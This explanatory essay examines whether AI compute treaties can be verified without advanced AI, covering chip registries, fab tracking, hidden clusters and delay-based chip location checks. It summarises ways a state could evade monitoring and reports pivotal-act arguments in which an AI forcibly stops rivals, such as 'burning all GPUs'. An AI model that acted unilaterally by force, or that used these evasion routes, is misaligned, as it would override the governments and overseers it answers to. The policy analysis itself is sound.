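# Does Building Compute Monitoring and Chip Verification Require Advanced AI?

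## What is to be built and what it would mean to need AI for it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built for AI work, which companies install by the thousands in data centres. During training, a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip does per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An outsider who knows how many chips someone owns and what those chips have been doing can therefore set an upper limit on the size of the training runs the owner could have done.

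Lawmakers already use compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The threshold is a rough proxy for how dangerous an AI project is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of pre-training, the first big stage of training, because they find it unclear how to sort future projects into dangerous and safe ones. They think developers might ideally need approval for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe), but the field understands AI safety too poorly for that to be easy to discuss. The proxy also becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations, and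 a treaty may later have to cover what happens after pre-training.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the advantages compute has over the alternatives. The most capable models require it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips take up space and electricity, so people can find them. Chips can be counted, and governments can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Production also depends on a few companies, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

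### Why rivals want to check before they agree

Verification means checking that another party keeps an agreed rule without relying on its word. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. In a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be both.

Limits on AI need verification because of the incentives to break them. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a country that breaks a limit keeps the gains from stronger AI, while everyone bears the risk of catastrophe. Two governments could both prefer that neither race, and still race because each expects the other to cheat. Verification gives each government reason to think it would notice if the other cheated.

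In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on a draft treaty, Scher (2025) compares this with the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side wanted to see the other's weapons go out of service. He notes that the comparison is limited because governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. More money is also at stake. The market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments banned under the Montreal Protocol was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, was worth about $4 trillion when he spoke.

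Even basic facts, such as how many chips there are and where, can reveal military or commercial secrets, a problem the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the transparency-security tradeoff. A verifier therefore has to learn whether the rule is being followed and, ideally, nothing else. The system also has to work against a powerful cheater. Scher and Thiergart assume a government that owns the chips, can take them apart, and will spend billions of dollars on fooling the inspectors. They want measures that would make a forbidden training run take such a government more than a hundred times as long, though they add that weaker measures still help when several work together. Most of the doubt about whether anyone can build such a system comes from this standard, since auditing a cooperative company would be far easier.

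### The jobs, in order

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, governments would account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are busy with permitted work, which would leave too few chip-hours for a secret large training run.

1. Find the chips that exist and follow new ones out of the factory. In Scher's draft treaty the duty to declare chips starts at the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Eight cost about $200,000 to $300,000, so gaming computers fall outside.
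2. Prove that the chips stay where their owners declared them. Cameras and repeat visits can do this, or a chip can report its own location by timing its exchanges with servers around the world.
3. Observe what the chips do, with inspectors, with sensors on power and network traffic, or by narrowing the links between groups of chips so that they can answer users' questions but cannot easily pool their work in one big training run.
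4. Build rules into the hardware, by way of a secure processor in or beside the chip that reports on its work or blocks what an agreement forbids.
5. Prove how a given model was trained, for instance by letting a verifier rerun a sample of the declared work and compare results.

The other jobs depend on the first, because sensors and declarations provide no information about a cluster that nobody has found. Whether the first is needed can also depend on the others. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors might not need to know where a chip is if it could enforce its own licence anywhere. Scher's treaty adds a step in between, in which countries move their chips into a limited number of monitored sites. This would make monitoring cheaper but place much greater demands on the owners.

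### Where the idea of needing AI comes from

Nothing on that list obviously requires anything smarter than the engineers and inspectors who would do the work. The idea that it might need AI comes from an older discussion about what the first powerful AI system should be used for.

In a fundraising post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit, reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that such a future needs a stable period in which people can think without haste, which in turn needs an end to the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe. MIRI's staff thought ending that period would take some new technology, and they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities) to arrive before any other technology that would suffice. They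 therefore hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", one that does what its makers intend and can do only the few science and engineering tasks needed to end the danger. Some readers took this as permission to skimp on safety. MIRI replied in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that developers should work as hard as they can on alignment and also keep the AGI's abilities few, since each added ability is one more thing that can go wrong.

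That left open which tasks to choose. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines a pivotal act as an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects. It treats the central problem for any limited AI as finding an act that would let you build a system that does little else and is much safer as a result. Compute monitoring is hard to place in this scheme. The entry lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, but it counts preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, even temporarily, as a pivotal act, and a compute treaty that worked would seem to do that.

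Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doubted that any easy task would be enough to stop other actors from building AGI. In a September 2021 conversation, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that after the first AGI there would be, at best, three months to two years in which only a few actors had one, and that somebody had to use that time to stop the rest. If something less than superintelligence could do this, he said, "we could go do that thing right now", and he knew of no such thing. Ngo then suggested a narrower case, an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics. Yudkowsky was open to the idea, saying that if proving theorems could save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research to pursue.

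Arbital discusses much the same device, a sealed machine that can only output checkable proofs, but does not identify a theorem that would help. Compute verification offers at least a candidate. Formal verification gives a machine-checked proof that a design meets its specification, and it would be useful to prove that a chip's security functions contain no flaw of a given kind. Somebody would still have to make the chip, install it and persuade a rival to accept it.

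The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues, roughly, that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most AI, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. If the big players all hold back, they only delay this unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Building a weak, safe system does not help, because someone else builds the dangerous one six months later. An AI therefore has to do something large enough to stop everyone else. His example is burning all GPUs, which he calls a mild overestimate of the power required and says he does not advocate. If people could do such a thing unaided, they would do it now, but their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. The task therefore needs a system that can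 do what its makers cannot work out for themselves, and no such system is safe merely by being weak. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts."

This argument is strong for an act that one group imposes on unwilling others. It is weaker for a treaty, because "we can't do it now" can be true for several reasons. People may lack the idea, the ten thousand hours of engineering to carry it out, or only the other side's agreement. Yudkowsky infers from the failure that the idea is missing, and therefore that we need a system smarter than its makers. If engineering hours are missing instead, an AI with no new ideas could help a great deal, provided it is competent and someone can check its work.

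Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, rejects the idea that a single act must decide the matter in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI can lower the danger through many contributions, including faster safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. He expects AI to generate ideas and find problems in them well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He also objects to the use of force. In several of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano argues that any group with that power could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would treat it as a threat to their survival. He grants that success through ordinary political influence would be unusual by historical standards, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky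 gives humanity's survival by any means. The later *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes but still requires aligned AI capable enough to run it.

MIRI itself has since moved some way towards the political route. It told its supporters that it made policy one of its objectives in 2023 because public discussion after ChatGPT had made meaningful regulation look more likely. In a report written at MIRI, Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need came very soon, provided political will was strong and the monitored countries let inspectors in, because access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

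Scher and Thiergart also imagine the opposite case. In one of three short scenarios, which they present as plausible stories and not forecasts, an American company in the 2030s builds an AI that automates AI research, solves the main alignment problems and becomes superhuman. Its operators then give it the job of setting up a global monitoring regime. Its ideas are much better than anything in the 2024 report, but putting them into practice still takes trust, political buy-in and time for research steps that have to happen in sequence. Scher and Thiergart don't argue for this claim, and a reader persuaded by Yudkowsky might reply that such a system could simply impose the regime. Perhaps it could, but that would be the use of force Christiano objected to, and no longer an agreement that the parties verify.

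### Three claims and three kinds of AI

"Verification needs advanced AI" can mean that the job is impossible without it. Showing this would require naming a step that human experts could not complete even with unlimited time. It can also mean that people could do the job, but too late. That depends on when the system would be ready and when the danger arrives, and both dates are in dispute. Expert estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief ranged from two years for hardware-based checks to outright impossibility. Finally, it can mean only that AI makes the job cheaper, which might decide whether a government does it but is not a reason to wait for advanced AI.

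People easily confuse these claims, which lead to different advice. If the work is impossible without advanced AI, money spent on it today is mostly wasted. If it is possible but would finish too late, it makes sense to start the slowest steps now and use AI wherever it speeds them up.

The term "AI" also needs defining. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, are ordinary tools today. For example, a classifier might estimate from a cluster's power use whether it is training a model or serving customers. "Advanced AI" begins roughly with the engineering agents of 2026, which write, run and correct software for hours while a person sets the goal, and which match skilled engineers on some long tasks. The level beyond that is systems that outperform human experts across the board.

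The 2022 argument was mostly about superhuman AI, and there the too-late claim has its own problem. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building superhuman AI cannot depend on superhuman AI to design its inspections, unless everyone accepts whoever builds it first. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design checks today that would survive superintelligent opponents. Engineering agents avoid this circularity because they already exist, and the question is how much of the work they can do.

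### The test for each job

For each job in the list, we can ask who could do it now and, if nobody can, what is missing: knowledge, labour, factory time, access or consent. AI may supply knowledge, and it can certainly supply some kinds of labour. It can do little about factory time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that newly made chips would take more than a year to become a large fraction of all those in use, and better designs do not remove that wait. Access and consent have to come from governments.

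Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre this month with a list and a torch, but they lack permission to enter, and AI would not help with that. Chips that report their own location need more technical work. The timing method is well understood, but anyone who extracted the secret key with which a chip signs its reports could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would keep the key safe from a determined state. Fixing this would take some new knowledge, a lot of testing labour and then factory time, and AI might shorten the testing.

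One obstacle can sometimes replace another. If a government refuses to admit foreign inspectors, a problem of access becomes one of knowledge, because someone must invent a chip whose monitoring its owner cannot defeat. A proposal that seems to need advanced AI might not need it if the two sides admitted each other's inspectors.

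## Finding existing AI chips and tracking new ones

Inspectors need a list of AI chips before they can go and count them. In the low-tech procedure that Scher and Thiergart describe, each government declares the data centres that hold AI chips and counts the chips in each. Operators record each chip and its location in a registry and update the entry when the chip changes owner. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up.

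Inspectors then visit and ask to see a random sample of the chips on the list, which can be small. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 300 entries at random, the chance that all 300 chips are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If the operator has moved just 100 chips, 300 checks would find one missing about a quarter of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks.

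A count only covers the day of the visit, and an operator could move chips the following week. Where visits are too rare to rule this out, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding cameras and controls at the perimeter, citing nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent. Seals can show that somebody has tampered with a chip but don't prevent it, so they are only useful if the agreement also penalizes tampering.

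Honest declarations from a few companies would account for most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. The rest would be harder to find, as would any chips a government wanted to hide.

### Following new chips out of the factory

A new chip is easier to track than an existing one because inspectors can be in place before it is made. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the processor's circuits on silicon. Another plant packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips depend on. After testing, a manufacturer builds the chip into a server, which goes to a data centre.

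Few companies can do the early steps of making AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC dominates both fabrication and packaging, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make leading-edge high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant fabs. Inspectors could follow each chip from the fab through packaging and testing to a monitored data centre. Governments would by default refuse transfers outside the system, and would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not monitor. If tracking broke down altogether, governments could stop production everywhere, which is feasible because there are so few plants.

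Old chips went through the same plants, but nobody kept a central record of where they ended up. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its own records may not show which building the chips went to. Outsiders have to estimate ownership from financial data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spent on equipment. This gives a fair idea of how much each company owns, but it cannot identify individual chips. A government that could demand invoices would do much better. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a similar measure, a know-your-customer scheme, arguing that without one the United States cannot know how China is using compute.

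China is also where the narrow supply chain helps least. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a Chinese production line that becomes more independent each year, though it is short of memory for now. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as it can get at home, its 2028 output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But Chinese HBM production is growing, so the list of three memory makers will soon be incomplete. A treaty could track these chips only if China let inspectors into its plants, and a foreign government's influence over TSMC would not substitute for that.

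### Why hidden chips are the first thing to defeat inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that someone must control any capacity large enough to break an agreement. This gives them three problems: escape, where a monitored site does forbidden work; uncontrolled acquisition, where new chips reach a place that nobody monitors; and hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared or found. They then ask what happens to each as algorithms improve and a violation takes less compute. The point at which a measure stops working is its "enforcement breaking point".

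Monitoring chips at known locations works about as well when a violation takes 1,000 chips as when it takes 100,000, because inspectors can watch each chip. If the monitoring leaves doubts, someone can cut the power to the whole building. Monitoring costs more when a violation takes fewer chips, because more sites are worth watching.

Checks for uncontrolled acquisition also still work when a violator needs only a few chips, because inspectors track every chip. A small quantity is easier to steal in transit, though, and a government might eventually build a secret fab for simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a fab would still be larger and easier to spot than the clusters it supplied, so the search for clusters would fail before the search for fabs.

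Smaller hidden clusters are harder to find because they employ fewer people, draw less power, need less cooling, and resemble a larger number of innocent buildings. If governments control chip acquisition, they only need to search once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can leak out afterwards. But any chips they miss stay outside the system, and the violator can use them immediately.

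Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals for AI agreements and found that these concentrate on escape, the problem that seems most manageable. More important for a treaty, their own analysis assumes that each measure works as intended and leaves out how the United States and China would each check that the other was applying it at home. A government that runs its own tracking system could falsify the data, and then the measures against uncontrolled acquisition would fail too.

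### What the missing chips could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's counts to show the size of the problem. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had located facilities holding about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total.

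These are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips, although the paper calls them "chips". According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second divided by the figure for an Nvidia H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3.

Most of the 4.5 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch's "other" owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, firms that run their own models, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracing could account for many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

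That bound is imprecise, since a 5% error in the world total would amount to a million chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives intervals for most of its estimates that span a factor of about two. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately. More importantly, on these figures roughly 12 million chips had a known owner but no known location. That is fine if the owners answer honestly when asked where their chips are, but less reassuring if the suspected cheat is a government that can tell its companies what to answer.

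The 15% is out of date. It seems to come from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites. By September 2026, Epoch had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the same database gives 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. These are shares of a newer and larger total, so they can't be applied to the 20.2 million. But Epoch roughly tripled the located share in a year, mostly with public sources, which shows that the share depends heavily on how hard somebody looks.

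A million H100s would make a hundred clusters of 10,000, or a thousand clusters of 1,000. The risk from each cluster depends on the compute limit in the agreement. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the thresholds for an outright ban on training range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in Scher's draft treaty, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table assumes that an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in Epoch's figures, and that a training run gets a third of that in practice.

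| H100s | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 months | 5 years | Centuries |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 2.5 weeks | 6 months | 48 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 2 days | 2.5 weeks | 5 years |
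| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large buildings with many cooling units | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |

Breaking a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take tens of thousands of chips. Concealing 100,000 is difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out. If the ban were at 10²⁴ FLOP, a shipping container of chips would be enough to break it in six months.

Cooling sets the limit for finding data centres by satellite at about 10 MW. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States they are rare on small buildings. About 43% of commercial buildings larger than roughly 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a 2,000-square-metre building with a row of towers stands out. Data centres of 1 MW don't have these towers. A data-centre classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. It recognised every site above 10 MW in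 its sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the limit rests on this one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The limit can also be too low. Epoch notes that the standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips run hotter.

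Satellites work well for tracking a large site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026, when it held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. Epoch inferred that buildings were operating because the colours on their cooling fans were smeared, which showed that the blades were turning, and in one case because cars were parked in front. But the land clearing began after an official ceremony, and the estimate also used company disclosures. Coverage of China is still thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch's data, counts three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to what open sources can verify.

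Electricity records could fill part of the gap, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, though. At 10 MW, the candidates include these industrial customers and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable commercial customers, and a violator with a private generator would not appear in the utility's records.

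### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification should focus mainly on tracking chips. A large training run no longer has to happen in one place. A state could split 100,000 chips among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, and a government determined to cheat would pay for this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Some sites could use off-grid power, such as naval reactors. The United States alone has at least 100 of these, each with an electrical output of tens of megawatts or more.

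Buildings are also a poor target for regulation. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, more than 80% of the sector's electricity went to work other than AI. If every medium-sized data centre had to admit inspectors, most inspections would be of sites without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

A chip that is no longer tracked looks much like any other computer part, so finding it again means searching buildings. Tracking also depends on how "AI chip" is defined. If developers learn to pool gaming processors for large training runs, the registry will miss those processors. Scher and Thiergart want both kinds of monitoring, relying mainly on chip tracking, and the breaking points that Koopmanschap and Barten identify support that priority.

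The growth in AI compute also seems to favor starting fab tracking soon. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. At that rate, the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock, so fab tracking that began today would cover most AI compute within a few years. Each year of delay adds a larger batch of chips that somebody will have to find later.

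### What AI can add to the search

Ordinary machine learning already helps find AI chips. Clymer's classifier sorts satellite images. Epoch uses a simple statistical model to estimate a site's power from the number and size of its fans, and AI tools to search local permit databases for addresses and generator counts. Software can also match the serial numbers of chips leaving a packaging plant against customs forms, invoices and registry entries, and a classifier can pick out buyers whose orders don't fit their business. These tasks don't require AI that outperforms skilled people.

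More capable AI would help most by ruling out false alarms. Suppose a program screens two million commercial electricity customers for hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would then have 20,000 buildings to visit, almost none of which contain a hidden cluster. An AI agent that checked the permits, property records, job advertisements and deliveries for each address might cut the list to a few hundred. Human investigators could do the same checks, but 20,000 investigations would take a lot of labour, which the engineering agents of 2026 can supply.

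However skilled the analyst, looking for cooling towers in photographs won't find a cluster housed in a container without one. The distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so intercepting outside traffic also reveals little. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether new or combined methods could find smaller clusters. If advanced AI is necessary for any part of this work, it would be to invent such a method, and nobody has yet shown that one exists.

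Most of the better evidence depends on someone's consent. Utilities must agree to share power records, drones need permission to fly, and a technician who knows about a secret cluster must choose to talk. A government that controls the utilities, the airspace and what technicians can say is best placed to hide a cluster from a treaty partner.

A modest team of inspectors could, within a year, visit all 86 sites that Epoch had located by September 2026. These visits would cover more than two-fifths of the world's AI compute. Most of the sites are in the United States, so the US government would have to permit most of the visits.

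## Proving where a chip is

A verifier can check that declared chips have not moved by sending each one a message over the internet and timing its reply, instead of sending inspectors back every few weeks. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the sender.

More familiar ways of locating a device are too easy to fool. GPS signals are unreliable inside data centres and cheap to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a demonstration that cost about $200. Internet addresses are little better. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Chinese internet addresses, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, but warned that the chips might be elsewhere, with their traffic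 passing through China.

### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification relies on landmarks, which are servers at known places that the verifier trusts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have known beforehand, and starts a clock.
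3. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance and store it on a computer beside the landmark. No other machine can answer for the chip, since the reply requires the chip's own key. The landmark can time the reply, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

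The signal travels there and back within the measured time, which sets the greatest possible distance:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because signing takes time and internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the limit.

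Radio and laser signals outside fibre travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. A verifier worried that a cheat might use them can put that speed into the formula. The limit for a 10-millisecond reply is then 1,500 km, which is looser but which no technology can beat.

IAPS gives an example using real network measurements, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo responds in about 9.3 milliseconds, so it is within 933 km of Osaka and almost certainly not in China. A chip resold to Shanghai takes about 48.5 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 km away. That range includes most of China, which gives the verifier a reason to investigate.

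With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this on a cloud GPU. The timings ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data centres around the world, but not the true one. One of the 169 measuring points gave an impossibly short delay for its registered location, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong place. The calculation discarded that point because it disagreed with the others.

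### Why a cheat can add distance but not remove it

The owner of a chip in Shanghai can delay its replies to make it seem as far away as Australia, but this only enlarges the circle of possible locations, which still contains Shanghai. To make the chip seem close to Osaka, the owner would have to make the replies arrive sooner, and the speed of light limits how early they can arrive.

The usual worry is dark fibre, spare optical cable that companies rent out. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a cheat could use it to shorten response times and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a real threat to a verifier who estimates the chip's likely position by assuming that traffic takes the usual internet detours, but much less of a threat to one who uses only the strict limit. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka in a straight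 line, so even a perfectly direct cable needs 13.6 milliseconds for the round trip. A rule that accepts only replies within 10 milliseconds would therefore pass the Tokyo chip and reject the Shanghai one.

A laser link at the full speed of light could in principle make that trip in 9.1 milliseconds and pass the check. IAPS thinks this would take a lot of effort and might still fail, because converting the signal between fibre and laser also takes time. A landmark in Tokyo would remove the doubt, because a chip that answered it in 2 milliseconds would have to be within 300 km, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

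Locating a chip is harder near borders. The Russian city of Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a signal takes about one millisecond to travel there and back. To tell whether a chip is in Gdansk or Kaliningrad, a verifier would need a landmark in or very near Gdansk and replies in under a millisecond.

Strict limits also fail to clear many honest chips. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought that the vacuum limit might fail to clear them more than half the time. Internet routing can make delay a poor guide to distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. In 356 milliseconds, light in fibre could travel 35,600 km and back, and no two places on Earth are that far apart. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that anybody has cheated,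 although a fast one does show that a chip is near.

### What the method assumes and what it misses

The key must stay inside the chip, because a computer beside the landmark could use a copy to answer for a chip in another country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that location checks only need a chip that can reliably prove its identity. Better physical protection for the key would therefore make the checks much more trustworthy.

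The landmarks must also be trustworthy. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Using many landmarks helps, especially if they belong to different parties.

Finally, the chip has to be switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method does little while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when many smugglers divert them. If a registered chip never answers, the verifier knows something may be wrong but not where to look. Chips already in service are easier to check. If the verifier demands a reply every hour, for example, the owner has no time to fly a chip to another country and back, but could still falsely blame a missed reply on a network fault.

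A treaty requires more precise location checks than export controls do. American officials mostly want to know that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in China, while a treaty partner wants to know that a chip declared at a site in Inner Mongolia is there and not in an unmarked building across town. The verifier therefore needs a landmark very close to the declared site. IAPS reports that recent methods have a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, and a landmark inside the data centre could reduce the error further. But that landmark would be on the territory of the government being checked, and IAPS considers landmarks in China vulnerable to physical access by the Chinese military. The verifier would have to guard them with cameras and seals, and the Chinese government would have to allow it.

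Even perfect location checks don't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A chip could answer every challenge from its declared rack while training a forbidden model, and a customer in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

The verifier sees only a delay and a signature, which is an advantage for a government worried about its secrets. The verifier can learn even less if the chip does the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that contacts a landmark without identifying itself, calculates its own position, and reports only that it is inside a permitted area. This design requires hardware that both sides trust.

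### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest practical step so far is Fleet Intelligence, a data-centre monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in December 2025. Before the release, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, TRT World reported. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026).

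The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and connections to other chips, and streams the readings to a cloud service. Once a day, or on request, it also checks the chip's integrity. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration with a key that Nvidia can trace to its factory records. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values. The agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. The service is free for owners of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

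In that account Nvidia describes the integrity check in detail but does not explain how the service determines location. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, relaying The Register, adds that the software records network delays along with the other measurements, signs them all with the certificate built into the chip, and sends them to Nvidia. According to Infobae, the company also confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia has published much less about how well the location feature resists a cheating owner, which is what a treaty verifier would need to know.

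Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If each is worth two or three H100s, that is about 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's earlier count. Coverage should grow now that Nvidia requires some overseas cloud companies to use the tool. It is voluntary for other customers, and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

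Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but its signed integrity check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. This seems to be a product choice more than a limit of the H100, since researchers have already demonstrated delay-based location on H100s using the chips' existing ability to sign a statement of identity. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the demonstration rudimentary.

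### Cost and evasion compared

Cost estimates differ, but all are small. In 2024, IAPS expected a few dozen landmarks to be enough to tell whether chips were in restricted countries, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million for several years. Later estimates are based on a denser network of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. Avellar and Grunewald use the resulting range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Ten thousand H100s cost at least $250 million, so even $12.5 million a year is at most 5% of the price of one such cluster.

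Once the landmarks exist, using the timing method to check another chip costs almost nothing, while inspectors must travel to each new site. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the two methods in a cost-benefit analysis. They found the timing method more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of physical inspections. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, dates the finding to September 2026 and reports that the timing method was also the cheapest option.

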